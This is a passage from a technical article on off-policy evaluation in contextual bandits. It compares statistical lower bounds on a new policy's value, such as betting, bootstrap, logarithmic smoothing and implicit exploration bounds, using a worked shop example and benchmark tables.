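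That small excess matters in principle because the guarantee is asymptotic. The error probability approaches δ as the log grows, but no theorem limits it for a log of a given size. Karampatziakis and colleagues tested 2,400 intervals from 40 datasets and found that their 95% intervals contained the true value 97.5% of the time. Intervals based on a normal approximation were about as wide but contained it only 91.2% of the time, and the binomial intervals with rounded weights were typically 2.9 times as wide. But in a simulation by Kuzborskij and colleagues, the empirical-likelihood lower bound failed more often than it should when δ was small.

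### Betting against a value

More recent methods give similarly tight bounds with a finite-sample guarantee. They test each candidate value ν by tracking the wealth of an imaginary gambler who bets that the policy's true value is higher. She starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes a fixed share of her current wealth on each record, and the stake is multiplied by Xᵢ/ν. If the true value is ν, this ratio averages 1 and the game is fair, so her wealth has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The analyst can therefore reject every ν for which her wealth reaches 20, and the smallest remaining ν is a 95% lower bound on the policy's value. On the site's log, a stake of 2%, chosen in advance, gives a lower bound of 0.43.

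The bound does not involve the largest possible weight. Ryu and colleagues also avoid choosing a stake by dividing the starting wealth among all possible fixed stakes. Because the argument covers the bettor's wealth at every moment, it yields confidence sequences, which stay valid however often the analyst checks the data. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) builds several of these and finds them not much wider than asymptotic intervals. Some require the largest possible weight, but *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) points out that one does not.

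### Student's t and the bootstrap

Standard statistical software offers two simpler methods. Student's t assumes that X̄ has a normal distribution, and it subtracts the standard error times a constant:

V(π) ≥ X̄ − t × s/√n

With 1,000 records and δ = 0.05, t is 1.65. The bootstrap instead resamples the log with replacement to get a new one of the same size, then recomputes the estimate. It repeats this about 2,000 times and takes the 5th percentile of the new estimates as its bound. A version called BCa also corrects for skewness. On the site's log, Student's t and the basic bootstrap both give about 0.48, compared with 0.310 for empirical Bernstein.

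Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (*High Confidence Policy Improvement*, 2015) call algorithms that rely on such bounds "semi-safe" because they make a reasonable but false assumption. To test its effect, they drew samples of 20 to 2,000 values from a gamma distribution with a long upper tail, computed 95% lower bounds on its mean, and repeated this 100,000 times. The capped empirical Bernstein bound never failed. The t bound's failure rate was below 5% in small samples and approached 5% in large ones, while BCa's stayed near 5% throughout.

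The t bound is conservative here because samples that overstate the mean usually contain several very large values, which also increase the standard deviation. But the test was mild, because the standard deviation of that gamma distribution is only 0.7 times its mean, compared with about 4 times for the weighted rewards of A and about 45 times for those of B.

The approximations can also fail badly when a cost of zero stands for the best outcome. If half of all visitors would complain about B and the site codes complaints as positive costs, both methods report an upper bound of 0 whenever the log contains no complaint about B. In *Bootstrapping with Models*, Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016) met a related problem in tasks with negative rewards. Their bootstrap bounds were overconfident until they rescaled the returns to lie between 0 and 1. On that scale, the many weights near zero pull the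 estimate towards the worst outcome instead of the best.

Approximate bounds are popular mainly because they need less data. Hanna and colleagues report that in earlier experiments the bootstrap needed about a tenth as much data as concentration inequalities such as capped empirical Bernstein. They still recommend the exact methods when safety must be strictly guaranteed and enough data are available.

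## How does logarithmic smoothing give a tighter bound?

The usual way to derive a bound is to pick an estimator, such as IPS with a cap, and then work out how far it can be from the true value. Sakhi and colleagues instead first proved a bound that holds for a family of estimators, then looked for the member of the family that makes it tightest. The result was a new estimator, logarithmic smoothing (LS), whose bound has a short proof and does not involve the largest possible weight.

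### One bound for a family of estimators

The family contains every estimator that replaces each weighted reward X with a number H between 0 and X and averages the results. It includes IPS (where H = X), capping, and implicit exploration. Since H is never above X, none of these estimators overestimates a policy's value on average.

For any member of the family and any λ > 0 chosen in advance, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

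V(π) ≥ avg(H) − (λ/2) avg(H²) + (λ²/3) avg(H³) − … − (λ^(2L−1)/2L) avg(H^(2L)) − ln(1/δ)/(λn)

The analyst chooses L, which sets how many moments (averages of powers of H) the bound uses. These moments correspond to the first terms of the power series for log(1 + λH)/λ. The proof relies on the fact that the sum of an even number of these first terms never exceeds the logarithm.

With L = 1, only the first two averages remain, and the best H for each record maximises H − (λ/2)H². This expression rises until H reaches 1/λ and then falls, so the best H equals X when X is at most 1/λ, and 1/λ otherwise. This is the capped bound from the previous section, and the derivation shows why the cap belongs on the product of weight and reward.

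As L goes to infinity, the sum becomes log(1 + λH)/λ, which keeps rising with H. The best H is now X itself, with no cap. The logarithm does the damping, and the average is the LS estimate:

LS estimate = (1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + λXᵢ)/λ

For λ = 1/√1,000, or about 0.032, LS counts a weighted reward of 10 as 8.7, one of 100 as 45, and one of 1,000 as 110. With the same λ, the capped bound counts them as 8.4, 16 and 16, including the second-moment term. The two methods treat ordinary records almost alike, but LS gives more credit to rare records with large weighted rewards. At the same λ, the LS bound is never looser than the capped one.

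Using more moments does not always tighten the bound, because the series converges only if λX is at most 1. On one small dataset, Sakhi and colleagues found that the bound for plain IPS loosened between L = 4 and L = 8 but was tightest at L = ∞. They therefore proved the infinite case separately, without putting any condition on λ.

### The proof

Suppose overlap is complete, so the weighted rewards X₁, …, Xₙ are independent, non-negative and have mean V. Fix λ > 0 before looking at the logged data.

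1. For each record, form the factor (1 + λXᵢ)/(1 + λV). The numerator has mean 1 + λV, so the factor has mean 1.
2. Multiply the n factors together and call the product W. The records are independent, so the mean of the product is the product of the means, which is 1.
3. W is never negative. Markov's inequality states that a non-negative quantity with mean 1 reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, W is below 1/δ.
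4. Take logarithms. In that case Σ log(1 + λXᵢ) − n log(1 + λV) is less than ln(1/δ).
5. Divide by n and solve for V:

V ≥ [ exp( (1/n) Σ log(1 + λXᵢ) − ln(1/δ)/n ) − 1 ] / λ

As with capping, incomplete overlap can only lower the mean of X, so the bound remains valid.

Since eˣ − 1 is at least x, the right-hand side is at least the LS estimate minus ln(1/δ)/(λn). This deduction is the same for every policy, so on its own it would not distinguish between policies. The LS estimate adds caution that varies by policy, because the logarithm shrinks large weighted rewards the most.

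On the site's log, 60 weighted rewards are 10 and the rest are 0. With λ = 1/√1,000 and δ = 0.05:

- The average of log(1 + λX) is 0.06 × log(1.316) = 0.01649, so the LS estimate is 0.521.
- Subtracting ln(20)/1,000 = 0.00300 leaves 0.01349.
- The bound is (exp(0.01349) − 1)/0.0316 = 0.430, or a risk of at most −0.430.

The same calculation works for item B, despite its weight of 1,000. If the log contains one rewarded record of B, the IPS estimate is 1.0, the LS estimate is 0.11, and the bound is 0.015. The bound is weak because a single record provides little evidence.

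### λ as a stake

The product W is the wealth of the gambler from the previous section, who bets that the policy's value is higher than some candidate ν. If ν takes the place of V, each factor can be rewritten as

(1 + λX)/(1 + λν) = (1 − b) + b · X/ν, with b = λν/(1 + λν)

The share b is her stake, so λ determines how much she bets. Against ν = 0.40, she stakes about 1.2% of her wealth on each record. She loses that stake in 940 rounds and multiplies her wealth by 1.3 in each of the other 60, finishing with about 50 times her starting wealth. This exceeds the threshold of 20, so the analyst rejects 0.40. Against ν = 0.50, she finishes with 2.2 times her starting wealth, so 0.50 remains possible. The LS bound is 0.430, the value of ν at which she finishes with exactly 20 times her starting wealth.

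*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* writes the same factor as 1 + bet × (X − ν). The bet can be anything from 0 up to but not including 1/ν, and it can change from record to record as long as it depends only on earlier records. LS corresponds to a bet of λ/(1 + λν), which is always below 1/ν, so the bound is valid for every positive λ, although a bad choice makes it loose.

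That paper suggests a rule that adjusts the bet to the variance observed so far, and notes that no betting rule is best on every problem. LS keeps the bet fixed, which gives it a closed formula. When the bets change, the analyst usually has to search over values of ν, and the answer depends on the order of the records.

### What λ trades off

A small λ damps the weighted rewards very little but makes the deduction ln(1/δ)/(λn) large. A large λ does the opposite. On the site's log:

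| λ | LS estimate | Deduction | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.591 | 0.999 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.572 | 0.300 | 0.273 |
| 0.032 (1/√n) | 0.521 | 0.095 | 0.430 |
| 0.1 | 0.416 | 0.030 | 0.393 |
| 1 | 0.144 | 0.003 | 0.151 |

(The bound is slightly above the estimate minus the deduction because it uses the exponential form. Where the formula gives a negative number, the table shows 0.)

For moderate weights, the damping costs about (λ/2) × E[X²]. The sum of this cost and the deduction is smallest at

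λ = √( 2 ln(1/δ) / (n E[X²]) )

The best λ therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but it also depends on E[X²], which the analyst does not know. Sakhi and colleagues set λ = 1/√n in their evaluation experiments. This suits the site's log unusually well, because the average of X² is 6 and 2 ln 20 is also about 6.

The analyst must fix λ before seeing the rewards, because steps 1 and 2 of the proof treat it as a constant. Her choice may depend on n, δ and the two policies. Picking the best λ after seeing the rewards would raise the bound on this log only from 0.430 to 0.434, and the guarantee would no longer hold. She could keep the guarantee while trying five values by using δ/5 for each, but the highest bound she could then reach is about 0.40, which is lower than the 0.430 she gets from a single fixed λ.

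A λ chosen for a small log is also wrong for a large one. If the site kept λ at 0.032 while it collected records without limit, the deduction would shrink to zero, but the damping would remain. The bound would level off at about 0.526, even if the true value is 0.60.

### Bias and variance

Sakhi and colleagues describe the cost of smoothing with a single quantity:

S = E[ X² / (1 + λX) ]

The LS estimate is too low on average by at most λS, and its variance is at most S/n. S is never more than V/λ, so the variance is at most 1/(λn) for any positive λ, even if the weights have no upper limit. Earlier estimators in the family got a finite variance by capping each term, whereas LS uses a logarithm, which grows slowly but without limit.

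Item B has a true value of 0.5, and its IPS estimate has a standard deviation of 0.71. LS with λ = 1/√1,000 cuts the standard deviation to 0.08, but it does so by discarding most of B's value, so the estimate averages only 0.055. For item A, whose true value we can take to be 0.60, the standard deviation falls only from 0.075 to 0.065, and the average falls to 0.52.

Errors in both directions are also under control. If λ is √(ln(2/δ)/(n E[X²])), then with probability at least 1 − δ the LS estimate is within

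2 √( E[X²] ln(2/δ) / n )

of the true value. Statisticians call this sub-Gaussian behaviour, because the error grows with the confidence level as slowly as it does for a normal distribution. Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 widens the margin by a factor of only 1.5. With nothing but a finite variance to go on, the standard guarantee (Chebyshev's inequality) would widen by a factor of 10. An earlier estimator by Metelli, Russo and Restelli has the same property with a larger constant. But this λ requires E[X²], so the result describes what LS can achieve rather than a recipe.

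### Implicit exploration

The closest competitor is the implicit exploration (IX) estimator, which researchers first developed for online learning. Gabbianelli, Neu and Papini (2023), in *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right*, adapted it to logged data. It adds a constant γ to every propensity:

IX estimate = (1/n) Σᵢ π(aᵢ|xᵢ) rᵢ / (π₀(aᵢ|xᵢ) + γ)

The effect resembles mixing some uniformly random choices into the logging policy, hence the name. No record's weight can exceed 1/γ, however small its propensity.

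Gabbianelli and colleagues noticed that earlier analyses had treated overestimates and underestimates alike. Weighted rewards cannot be negative, so the extreme errors of IPS are all overestimates. They used a separate inequality for each direction, which gave tighter results and removed the assumption, common in earlier work, that the logging policy gives every action at least some minimum probability in every context.

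With γ = λ/2, the IX bound is

V(π) ≥ IX estimate − ln(1/δ)/(λn)

On the site's log, each rewarded record of A counts as 1/(0.1 + 0.0158) = 8.63. The IX estimate is 0.518 and the IX bound is 0.423, compared with a bound of 0.430 for LS.

Sakhi and colleagues proved that LS is never looser than IX at the same λ. Their proof turns the LS bound into the IX bound in three steps, each of which can only lower it:

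1. Replace eˣ − 1 by x. This lowers the bound on the site's log from 0.430 to 0.427.
2. Replace log(1 + λX) by the smaller quantity λX/(1 + λX/2). This lowers it to 0.423.
3. The denominator of each term is now π₀ + (λ/2)πr, where π is the target policy's probability of the recorded action. Replace πr by 1, the largest value it can have. For A this changes nothing, because the target policy always takes A and the only records that count have reward 1.

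The first two steps lose more when λ is large, which under the default means that there are few records. If logs of other sizes had the same proportions as the site's (one visit in ten shows A, and 60% of those end in a reward), the three bounds would be:

| Records | Capped, L = 1 | IX | LS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000 | 0.100 | 0.117 |
| 1,000 | 0.413 | 0.423 | 0.430 |
| 10,000 | 0.542 | 0.541 | 0.543 |

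At 10,000 records the choice hardly matters. At 100, the capped bound is useless and the other two are merely poor.

The third step loses most when the target policy spreads its choices over many actions. Suppose A is ten similar coats instead of one. The logging policy shows each with probability 0.01, and the target policy picks one of the ten at random, so every weight is still 0.1/0.01 = 10. With the same 60 rewarded records, the LS bound is again 0.430. But IX adds 0.0158 to a propensity of 0.01, so each rewarded record now counts as 3.9 instead of 8.6, and the bound falls to 0.14. No other γ would raise it above 0.15. The LS bound stays the same because LS damps a record according to its weighted reward, which has not changed, whereas IX uses the propensity alone, even if the target policy also rarely takes the action.

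The proof guarantees only that LS is at least as tight as these two bounds at the same λ. Other bounds can be tighter, such as the exact binomial calculation, which gives 0.48 on the site's log. LS also does not use the fact that the weights have mean 1. How much the bounds differ on real datasets has to be measured.

### Negative rewards and predictive models

The proof needs non-negative rewards, since Markov's inequality fails if a factor can be negative. For ordinary costs, shifting the scale is enough to meet this requirement. The restriction is a bigger problem for doubly robust estimators, which combine IPS with a model that predicts rewards. They start from the model's prediction for the target policy and use the weight only to correct the model's error on the recorded action. If the predictions are good, the corrections are small and the variance falls.

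But a correction can be very negative. Suppose the model predicts 0.5 for every action, and a visitor whose weight is 1,000 gives no reward. The doubly robust value of that record is 0.5 + 1,000 × (0 − 0.5) = −499.5. With λ = 0.032, the numerator 1 + λX is about −15. Sakhi and colleagues left a doubly robust version of their bound to future work.

The betting literature already had a partial remedy. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* caps the model's prediction at k/w, where w is the record's weight, so that no value can fall below −k. The bets must then stay below 1/(ν + k). A larger k makes more use of the model but requires smaller bets. In simulations with easily predicted rewards, a larger k gave tighter bounds on long logs and looser ones on short logs.

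### Logging policies that change

Step 2 of the proof assumes independent records. If a log listed every visit twice, each factor would be squared, and the mean of the square is above 1 whenever the factor varies. The product would then reach 1/δ too often. Real logs rarely contain exact copies, but their records are often dependent because they come from several logging policies, each trained on the data that the earlier ones collected.

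Haddouche and Sakhi (2026) extended the method to this case in *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing*. They weight each record using the policy that was running when it was logged. Given everything recorded earlier, the next factor still has mean 1, so the gambler's game is still fair. They replace Markov's inequality with Ville's, which limits the chance that her wealth ever reaches 1/δ. The resulting bound holds after every batch of data simultaneously. Its PAC-Bayesian form covers many policies at once and can be used for learning. A more general version allows the population of visitors to change over time, but the results on how fast the learned policies improve still assume a stable population.

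They also changed what the bound measures. The error guarantee for LS contains a variance term that stays positive even if the logging policy is already the best one, which limits how fast learning can converge. Their adjusted estimator in effect replaces the weighted reward X with X − r, where r is the recorded reward. The mean of X − r is the target policy's value minus the logging policy's. Since X − r is never below −1, the same proof works for any λ below 1.

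For a single policy, this gives a direct bound on the improvement. On the site's log, X − r is 9 for the 60 rewarded records of A, −1 for the other 340 rewarded records and 0 for the rest. With λ = 1/√1,000, the target policy is better than the logging policy by at least 0.035, with 95% confidence. Subtracting 0.40 from the LS bound gives 0.030, but this treats 0.40 as the logging policy's exact value when it is only an estimate.

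The adjustment speeds up learning if the best action is clearly better than the others and the logging policies keep choosing it often enough. Haddouche and Sakhi tested this on an image dataset with 100 classes, holding the total number of records fixed. With one round of data collection, the learned policy had a value of 0.207 with the adjustment and 0.197 without it. With 100 rounds, the values were 0.558 and 0.508. Updating the policy more often raised its value much more than the adjustment did.

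### Heavier tails and very large action sets

*Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) objects that the error guarantee for LS needs a finite E[X²]. It proposes another estimator for weighted rewards with heavier tails and derives a better convergence rate for it. The objection applies to how fast the LS estimate approaches the true value, but the LS lower bound on that value is valid even if E[X²] is infinite, because its proof uses only the mean of X.

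Smoothing cannot add information that the log lacks, and Sakhi and colleagues expect their method to perform poorly when the number of actions is extremely large. They suggest combining it with methods that group similar actions, so that a record of one coat also counts as evidence about the others. According to Aouali (2026), in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, objectives based on importance weights also have wide flat regions when there are very many actions, and a gradient-based search gets stuck there. A learning algorithm may therefore never find the policy with the best bound, even with better estimation.

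## What does the relative radius measure?

The relative radius measures the gap between a risk upper bound and the true risk, relative to the true risk. It is |U/R − 1|, where U is the upper bound and R is the true risk. Sakhi and colleagues use it to compare bounds across datasets where policies have different values, since a gap of 0.17 is small for a policy with a value of 0.90 but large for one with a value of 0.20.

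Both numbers are negative here, so the formula is easier to read in terms of the true value V and its lower bound L = −U. If the bound is valid, L is at most V, and

relative radius = 1 − L/V = (V − L)/V

The relative radius is the share of the policy's true value that the bound fails to guarantee. It is 0 when the bound is exact and 1 when the lower bound L is 0. The analyst knows without any data that the value is at least 0, so she can always raise a negative lower bound to 0, and a valid bound never needs a radius above 1.

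If the true value of "always take A" is 0.60, the bounds from the site's log of 1,000 records have these radii:

| Bound | Value is at least | Relative radius | Above 0.40? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.213 | 0.645 | No |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.310 | 0.484 | No |
| Implicit exploration (IX) | 0.423 | 0.294 | Yes |
| Logarithmic smoothing (LS) | 0.430 | 0.284 | Yes |

### How small the radius has to be

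The last column compares each bound with a baseline of 0.40, the value of the policy now running. If ρ is the relative radius, then L = V(1 − ρ), and the bound exceeds a baseline B when V(1 − ρ) > B, or

ρ < 1 − B/V

For a policy worth 0.60 and a baseline of 0.40, the limit on the relative radius is 0.333. Only IX and LS are below this limit, so the same log leads to approval with either of them and rejection with the other two formulas.

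Equivalently, a policy can pass a bound with radius ρ only if it is worth more than 1/(1 − ρ) times the baseline. With LS's radius of 0.284, it has to be about 1.4 times as good as the current policy, and with Hoeffding's 0.645, about 2.8 times as good.

The site can use the condition to plan how much data to collect, although it can't check the condition directly because it doesn't know V. If A's value is 0.60, LS with λ = 1/√n needs about 700 records to get below the limit. If A's value is 0.44, a 10% improvement, the limit drops to 0.091 and LS needs about 15,700 records.

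These figures assume that rewards occur exactly as often as expected, but in practice the radius varies from log to log. With 1,000 records and a true value of 0.60, the LS bound exceeds 0.40 only if the log contains at least 57 rewarded records of A, which happens in about two-thirds of logs. The empirical Bernstein bound exceeds 0.40 only if the log contains at least 71, which happens in about 8% of logs.

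### Tightness on real datasets

Sakhi and colleagues measured the radii of five bounds on 11 public classification datasets. Following Kuzborskij and colleagues, they turned each dataset into a bandit problem. An example's features are the context, and the policy's guess at the label is the action. A correct guess earns a reward with probability 1 − ε and a wrong guess with probability ε. Since the dataset contains every correct label, the researchers can calculate the true value of any policy.

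Each policy has a most likely label for each example and a temperature τ that controls how often it picks a different label. The target policy's most likely label is always the correct one. The logging policy is "faulty" because its most likely label is wrong for some classes.

Their most detailed results come from kropt, a collection of 28,056 chess endgames in 18 classes, with ε = 0.2. The logging policy (τ = 0.25) picks its most likely label 76% of the time and each other label 1.4% of the time. The target policy (τ = 0.1) is almost always right. The weight of a correct label is therefore about 1.3 where the logging policy's most likely label is correct and about 72 where it is wrong.

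| Records | Self-normalised | Clipped empirical Bernstein | IX | Capped, L = 1 | LS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.000 | 0.917 | 0.373 | 0.364 | 0.362 |
| 1,024 | 0.794 | 0.554 | 0.226 | 0.240 | 0.213 |
| 4,096 | 0.472 | 0.327 | 0.126 | 0.147 | 0.117 |
| 16,384 | 0.257 | 0.138 | 0.041 | 0.049 | 0.035 |

The target policy's true value is about 0.80. With 256 records, LS guarantees a value of about 0.51, and clipped empirical Bernstein guarantees about 0.07. With 16,384 records, LS guarantees 0.77 and clipped empirical Bernstein 0.69. LS needs only about 3,000 records to guarantee 0.69.

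LS has a much smaller advantage over IX than over empirical Bernstein. At 16,384 records, a policy has to beat the baseline by 3.6% to pass with LS and by 4.3% to pass with IX. Switching to LS would help a site a lot if it uses empirical Bernstein, but only a little if it already uses IX.

The broader experiment used all 11 datasets, with three logging temperatures, three noise levels and five target temperatures, for about 500 combinations. LS had the lowest average radius on every dataset. These are seven of them:

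| Dataset | Records | Classes | Clipped empirical Bernstein | IX | LS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ecoli | 336 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.676 | 0.573 |
| arrhythmia | 452 | 13 | 1.00 | 0.677 | 0.548 |
| micro-mass | 571 | 20 | 0.840 | 0.394 | 0.311 |
| yeast | 1,484 | 10 | 0.660 | 0.307 | 0.254 |
| page-blocks | 5,473 | 5 | 0.547 | 0.371 | 0.312 |
| optdigits | 5,620 | 10 | 0.323 | 0.148 | 0.113 |
| kropt | 28,056 | 18 | 0.161 | 0.087 | 0.060 |

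Even the best bound guarantees less than half of the true value on ecoli, and clipped empirical Bernstein guarantees nothing there.

LS is the tightest of these five bounds, but the comparison left out the betting methods. Ryu and colleagues later proved a guarantee for their betting bound that depends on the standard deviation of the weighted rewards, whereas the published guarantee for LS depends on their mean square. Their method also has no λ to choose. Whether their bound or LS is tighter depends on the log. On the site's log, the version they used in their experiments gives a lower bound of 0.36, and the resulting radius of 0.40 is too large to approve A. But suppose the target policy is the logging policy itself and 950 of 1,000 visits end in a reward. Their bound is then 0.92, while LS with λ = 1/√n gives 0.85. LS could reach 0.93 with a λ of about 0.36, but the analyst would have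 to guess that value in advance.

### Sample size, overlap and randomness

For a policy that always takes one action, a short calculation shows what determines the radius. Let p be the action's propensity, the same on every visit. A weighted reward is then 1/p with probability pV and 0 otherwise, so its mean square is V/p. With the best λ, the LS bound falls short of V by roughly √(2 ln(1/δ) × V/(pn)). Dividing by V gives

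relative radius ≈ √( 2 ln(1/δ) / (n p V) )

The product npV is the expected number of rewarded records of that action. With δ = 0.05, the radius is roughly √(6/npV). For A, npV is 60, which gives a radius of about 0.32, close to the actual 0.284. A radius of 0.1 requires about 600 rewarded records.

Halving the propensity or the reward rate therefore increases the relative radius as much as discarding half the log. The benchmark results look better than what a shop can expect because a nearly ideal policy earns a reward on most of the datasets' examples, while only a few shoppers in a thousand click. Suppose a shop shows 80 items equally often and visitors click 0.42% of the time. It gets one click on a given item per 19,000 visits and needs about 11 million visits for a radius of 0.1. With the default λ of 1/√n, which deducts far too much for such rare rewards, it needs about 57 million.

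Page-blocks has almost four times as many records as yeast, yet its radius is larger, probably because of overlap. About 90% of its examples belong to one class. If the logging policy is faulty on that class, then most of the log consists of wrong guesses, which provide little information about a policy that guesses right.

Making the target policy more random has two opposing effects on the relative radius. On kropt without noise, raising the target's temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers its value from about 1.00 to 0.30, which makes any given gap a larger share of the value. It also lowers the largest weight from about 72 to 22, which makes the gap smaller. Averaged over all the datasets, the two effects nearly cancel for LS, whose relative radius goes from 0.308 to 0.323. For IX, which damps records by their propensity alone, the relative radius rises from 0.332 to 0.432.

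### The choice of zero

The relative radius depends on which outcome counts as zero. Suppose the site adds 1 to every reward, so that a visit earns 2 with a click and 1 without. The true value of A becomes 1.60. If the site also adds 1 to the LS bound it has already computed, the bound becomes 1.43 and the radius falls from 0.284 to 0.107, even though the site has learned nothing new about A. The decision stays the same, since the baseline rises to 1.40 and the limit on the radius falls to 0.125.

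The problem is worse if the site adds the 1 to each reward before weighting. Each of the 40 unrewarded records of A then contributes 10, and each of the 60 rewarded ones contributes 20. The LS bound becomes 1.205, or 0.205 on the old scale. The radius falls from 0.284 to 0.247, even though the bound has lost more than half its value and no longer exceeds the baseline. A better λ would raise the bound only to about 0.23.

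This happens because IPS multiplies a constant by the weights as if it were a reward. The self-normalised estimate does not have this problem, as *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits* (2024) points out. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes how to fix IPS by subtracting a constant β from every reward before weighting and adding it back at the end. The estimate stays unbiased, and the analyst can calculate from the log which β gives the lowest variance. This fix has limited use for LS because the proof for LS needs non-negative rewards. The analyst can therefore subtract no more than the smallest possible reward, so the worst outcome should count as 0.

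A relative measure also becomes unstable as the true value approaches zero. If a policy is worth 0.001, a gap of 0.0005 gives a radius of 0.5, and if the policy is worth nothing, the radius is undefined. For this reason, Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, designed some of the simulated outcomes to stay well above zero. Li also found the opposite problem in data on 11,400 pairs of twins, where outcomes differed little between policies. The IPS error there was only 1.6% of the total value, but 62% of the difference between the best and worst achievable policies.

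Li's remedy on other datasets was to divide the error by the improvement over treating nobody. The same can be done for bounds by dividing the gap V − L by the improvement V − B, which gives 0.85 for LS, 0.88 for IX, 1.45 for empirical Bernstein and 1.94 for Hoeffding. The policy passes if this ratio is below 1, and adding a constant to V, L and B doesn't change the ratio. However, calculating it still requires the true value, and it becomes unstable when the new policy is barely better than the old one.

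### What an analyst can check

Outside a benchmark, nobody knows the true value, so the relative radius can't be computed. Using the IPS estimate in its place is misleading, because chance moves the estimate and the bound in the same direction. If the log contained 70 rewarded records of A, the estimate would be 0.70 and the LS bound 0.518, so the radius would appear to be 0.26 when it is actually 0.14. With 50 rewarded records, it would appear to be 0.32 when it is actually 0.43.

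Comparing L with the baseline does not require the radius. To see how tight the bound is, the analyst can also compute an upper bound on the value, and Kuzborskij and colleagues suggest looking at the width between the two. On the site's log, applying LS to 1 − r instead of r gives an upper bound of 0.746 on the value of A. The two bounds hold together with at least 90% confidence. When they do, the relative radius is at most 1 − 0.430/0.746, or about 0.42, a limit the site can calculate from its own log.

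If the interval is wide, the weights can help to explain why. The effective sample size is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares:

ESS = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

For A, the effective sample size is 1,000²/10,000 = 100, which is the number of records with A. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) recommends reporting it as a fraction of the number of logged records, together with the heaviest record's share of the total weight.

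Large logs can have a tiny effective sample size (ESS), especially if the weights multiply over several decisions. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of stroke treatment, had records of 44,894 patients but an ESS of 93.6. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Lee et al., 2026) reports an ESS of 1.9 for one policy on 500 patients, with two thirds of the total weight on a single patient.

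A high ESS does not guarantee a tight bound, because its formula does not include rewards. If only 6 of the 100 records of A had ended in a reward, the ESS would still be 100, but the LS bound would be 0. The analyst should also count the rewarded records that carry weight.

Li tested how well the ESS predicts errors in IPS estimates. Across 540 combinations of datasets, policies and logging conditions, a lower ESS was associated with a larger error (correlation −0.41). But when Li ranked 12 policies on the same log, the median correlation was only −0.11, and it was not negative in 42% of 450 logs. The ESS is therefore more useful for deciding which log to collect than for comparing policies on an existing log. The stroke study cites a common rule that the ESS should be at least 10% of the log, but Li found that such thresholds do not carry over from one dataset to another.

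The ESS also depends on correct propensities. When Li replaced the true propensities with one overall average, the largest errors occurred where the ESS was highest. With a constant propensity, every matching record gets the same weight, so the ESS equals the number of matches. In Li's data, matches were most common where the true propensities were most extreme.

The average weight gives another check, because it should be close to 1 if overlap is complete. Suppose the logging policy never shows A to members, who make up a fifth of the site's visitors, and shows it to everyone else with probability 0.1. The weights then average about 0.8. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) shows that the value lost through capping is at most the largest possible reward times the amount by which the average capped weight falls below 1. The same argument applies here, so the part of A's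 value missing from the log is at most 0.2 times the largest possible reward, give or take sampling error. Collecting more records with the same logging policy will not reduce that figure, but showing A to some members will.

### Narrow intervals that miss the truth

A narrow interval is useful only if it contains the true value. Lee and colleagues at Thumbtack tested whether intervals did so on a public sample of about 10,000 impressions from the fashion site ZOZOTOWN. The site had also run the target policy, so they could compare each interval with the click rate of 0.00420 observed under that policy.

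The direct method, which scores a policy by a model's predictions, gave a 95% interval from 0.00438 to 0.00474. The intervals from weighted estimates were about 20 times wider, at around 0.008, which is almost twice the click rate of 0.00420. But the wide intervals contained the click rate and the narrow one did not. The width of the direct method's interval reflected only how much the model's predictions varied between resampled logs, so it didn't account for any error the model made every time.

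This example is weaker than it looks. If the rate of 0.00420 also comes from about 10,000 impressions, it is based on 42 clicks and has a standard error of about 0.0006. The policy's long-run click rate could then easily lie inside the model's interval.

Lee and colleagues found the same problem on data without this uncertainty. They converted covertype, a dataset of forest types with 7 classes, into a bandit problem, so the labels gave the exact value of the target policy, 0.729. The model's interval, from 0.679 to 0.688, did not contain this value. It was about six times narrower than the weighted intervals, which again contained it. On simulated data, the model's error was about 0.10 and did not shrink as the log grew from 500 records to 50,000. Lee and colleagues attribute the errors to a poor model under limited overlap. A richer model might reduce them.

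On covertype the model was too pessimistic, so the lower end of its interval was still a valid lower bound. On the ZOZOTOWN data it was too optimistic, judging by the observed rate, and the lower end was not a valid lower bound. That lower end, 0.00438, is only 4% above the observed rate of 0.00420, so the relative radius is 0.043, about as small as the best results on kropt. The relative radius uses the absolute difference, so a bound that is 4% too high scores the same as one that is 4% too low.

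A method can therefore score well on relative radius by producing bounds that fail with probability greater than δ. In simulations by Kuzborskij and colleagues, the empirical-likelihood bound was very close to the true value on average, but it failed too often at small δ. Judged by relative radius alone, it would have beaten their valid but looser bound.

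## Do tighter bounds lead to better choices of policy?

Tighter bounds often lead to better choices of policy, but not always. A site with several candidate policies can compute an upper bound on the risk of each and deploy the one with the lowest bound, which is also the one with the highest lower bound on value. Tighter bounds improve this choice only if they change which policy has the lowest bound. A method that lowered every candidate's bound by 0.05 would lead the site to deploy the same policy.

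With LS, the policy with the best bound is the one with the highest LS estimate, because the deduction ln(1/δ)/(λn) is the same for every policy. In the site's choice between "always take A" and twenty rare items worth 0.5 each, choosing by IPS nearly always picks a rare item. With LS and λ = 1/√1,000, each rewarded record of a rare item adds 0.11 to that item's estimate, so an item needs five such records to overtake A's 0.521. At least one of the twenty items gets five or more in only about one log in 290.

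### Choosing and bounding with the same records

A 95% bound holds for a policy that the analyst fixed in advance, but it can fail more than 5% of the time when the bounds are used to choose the policy. Suppose two candidates have the same true value, each lower bound is too high in 5% of logs, and the site deploys the candidate with the higher bound. Because the true values are equal, the deployed policy's bound is too high whenever either bound is. If the two bounds never fail on the same log, this happens in 10% of logs. With 100 such candidates and independent failures, it would happen in 99.4% of logs.

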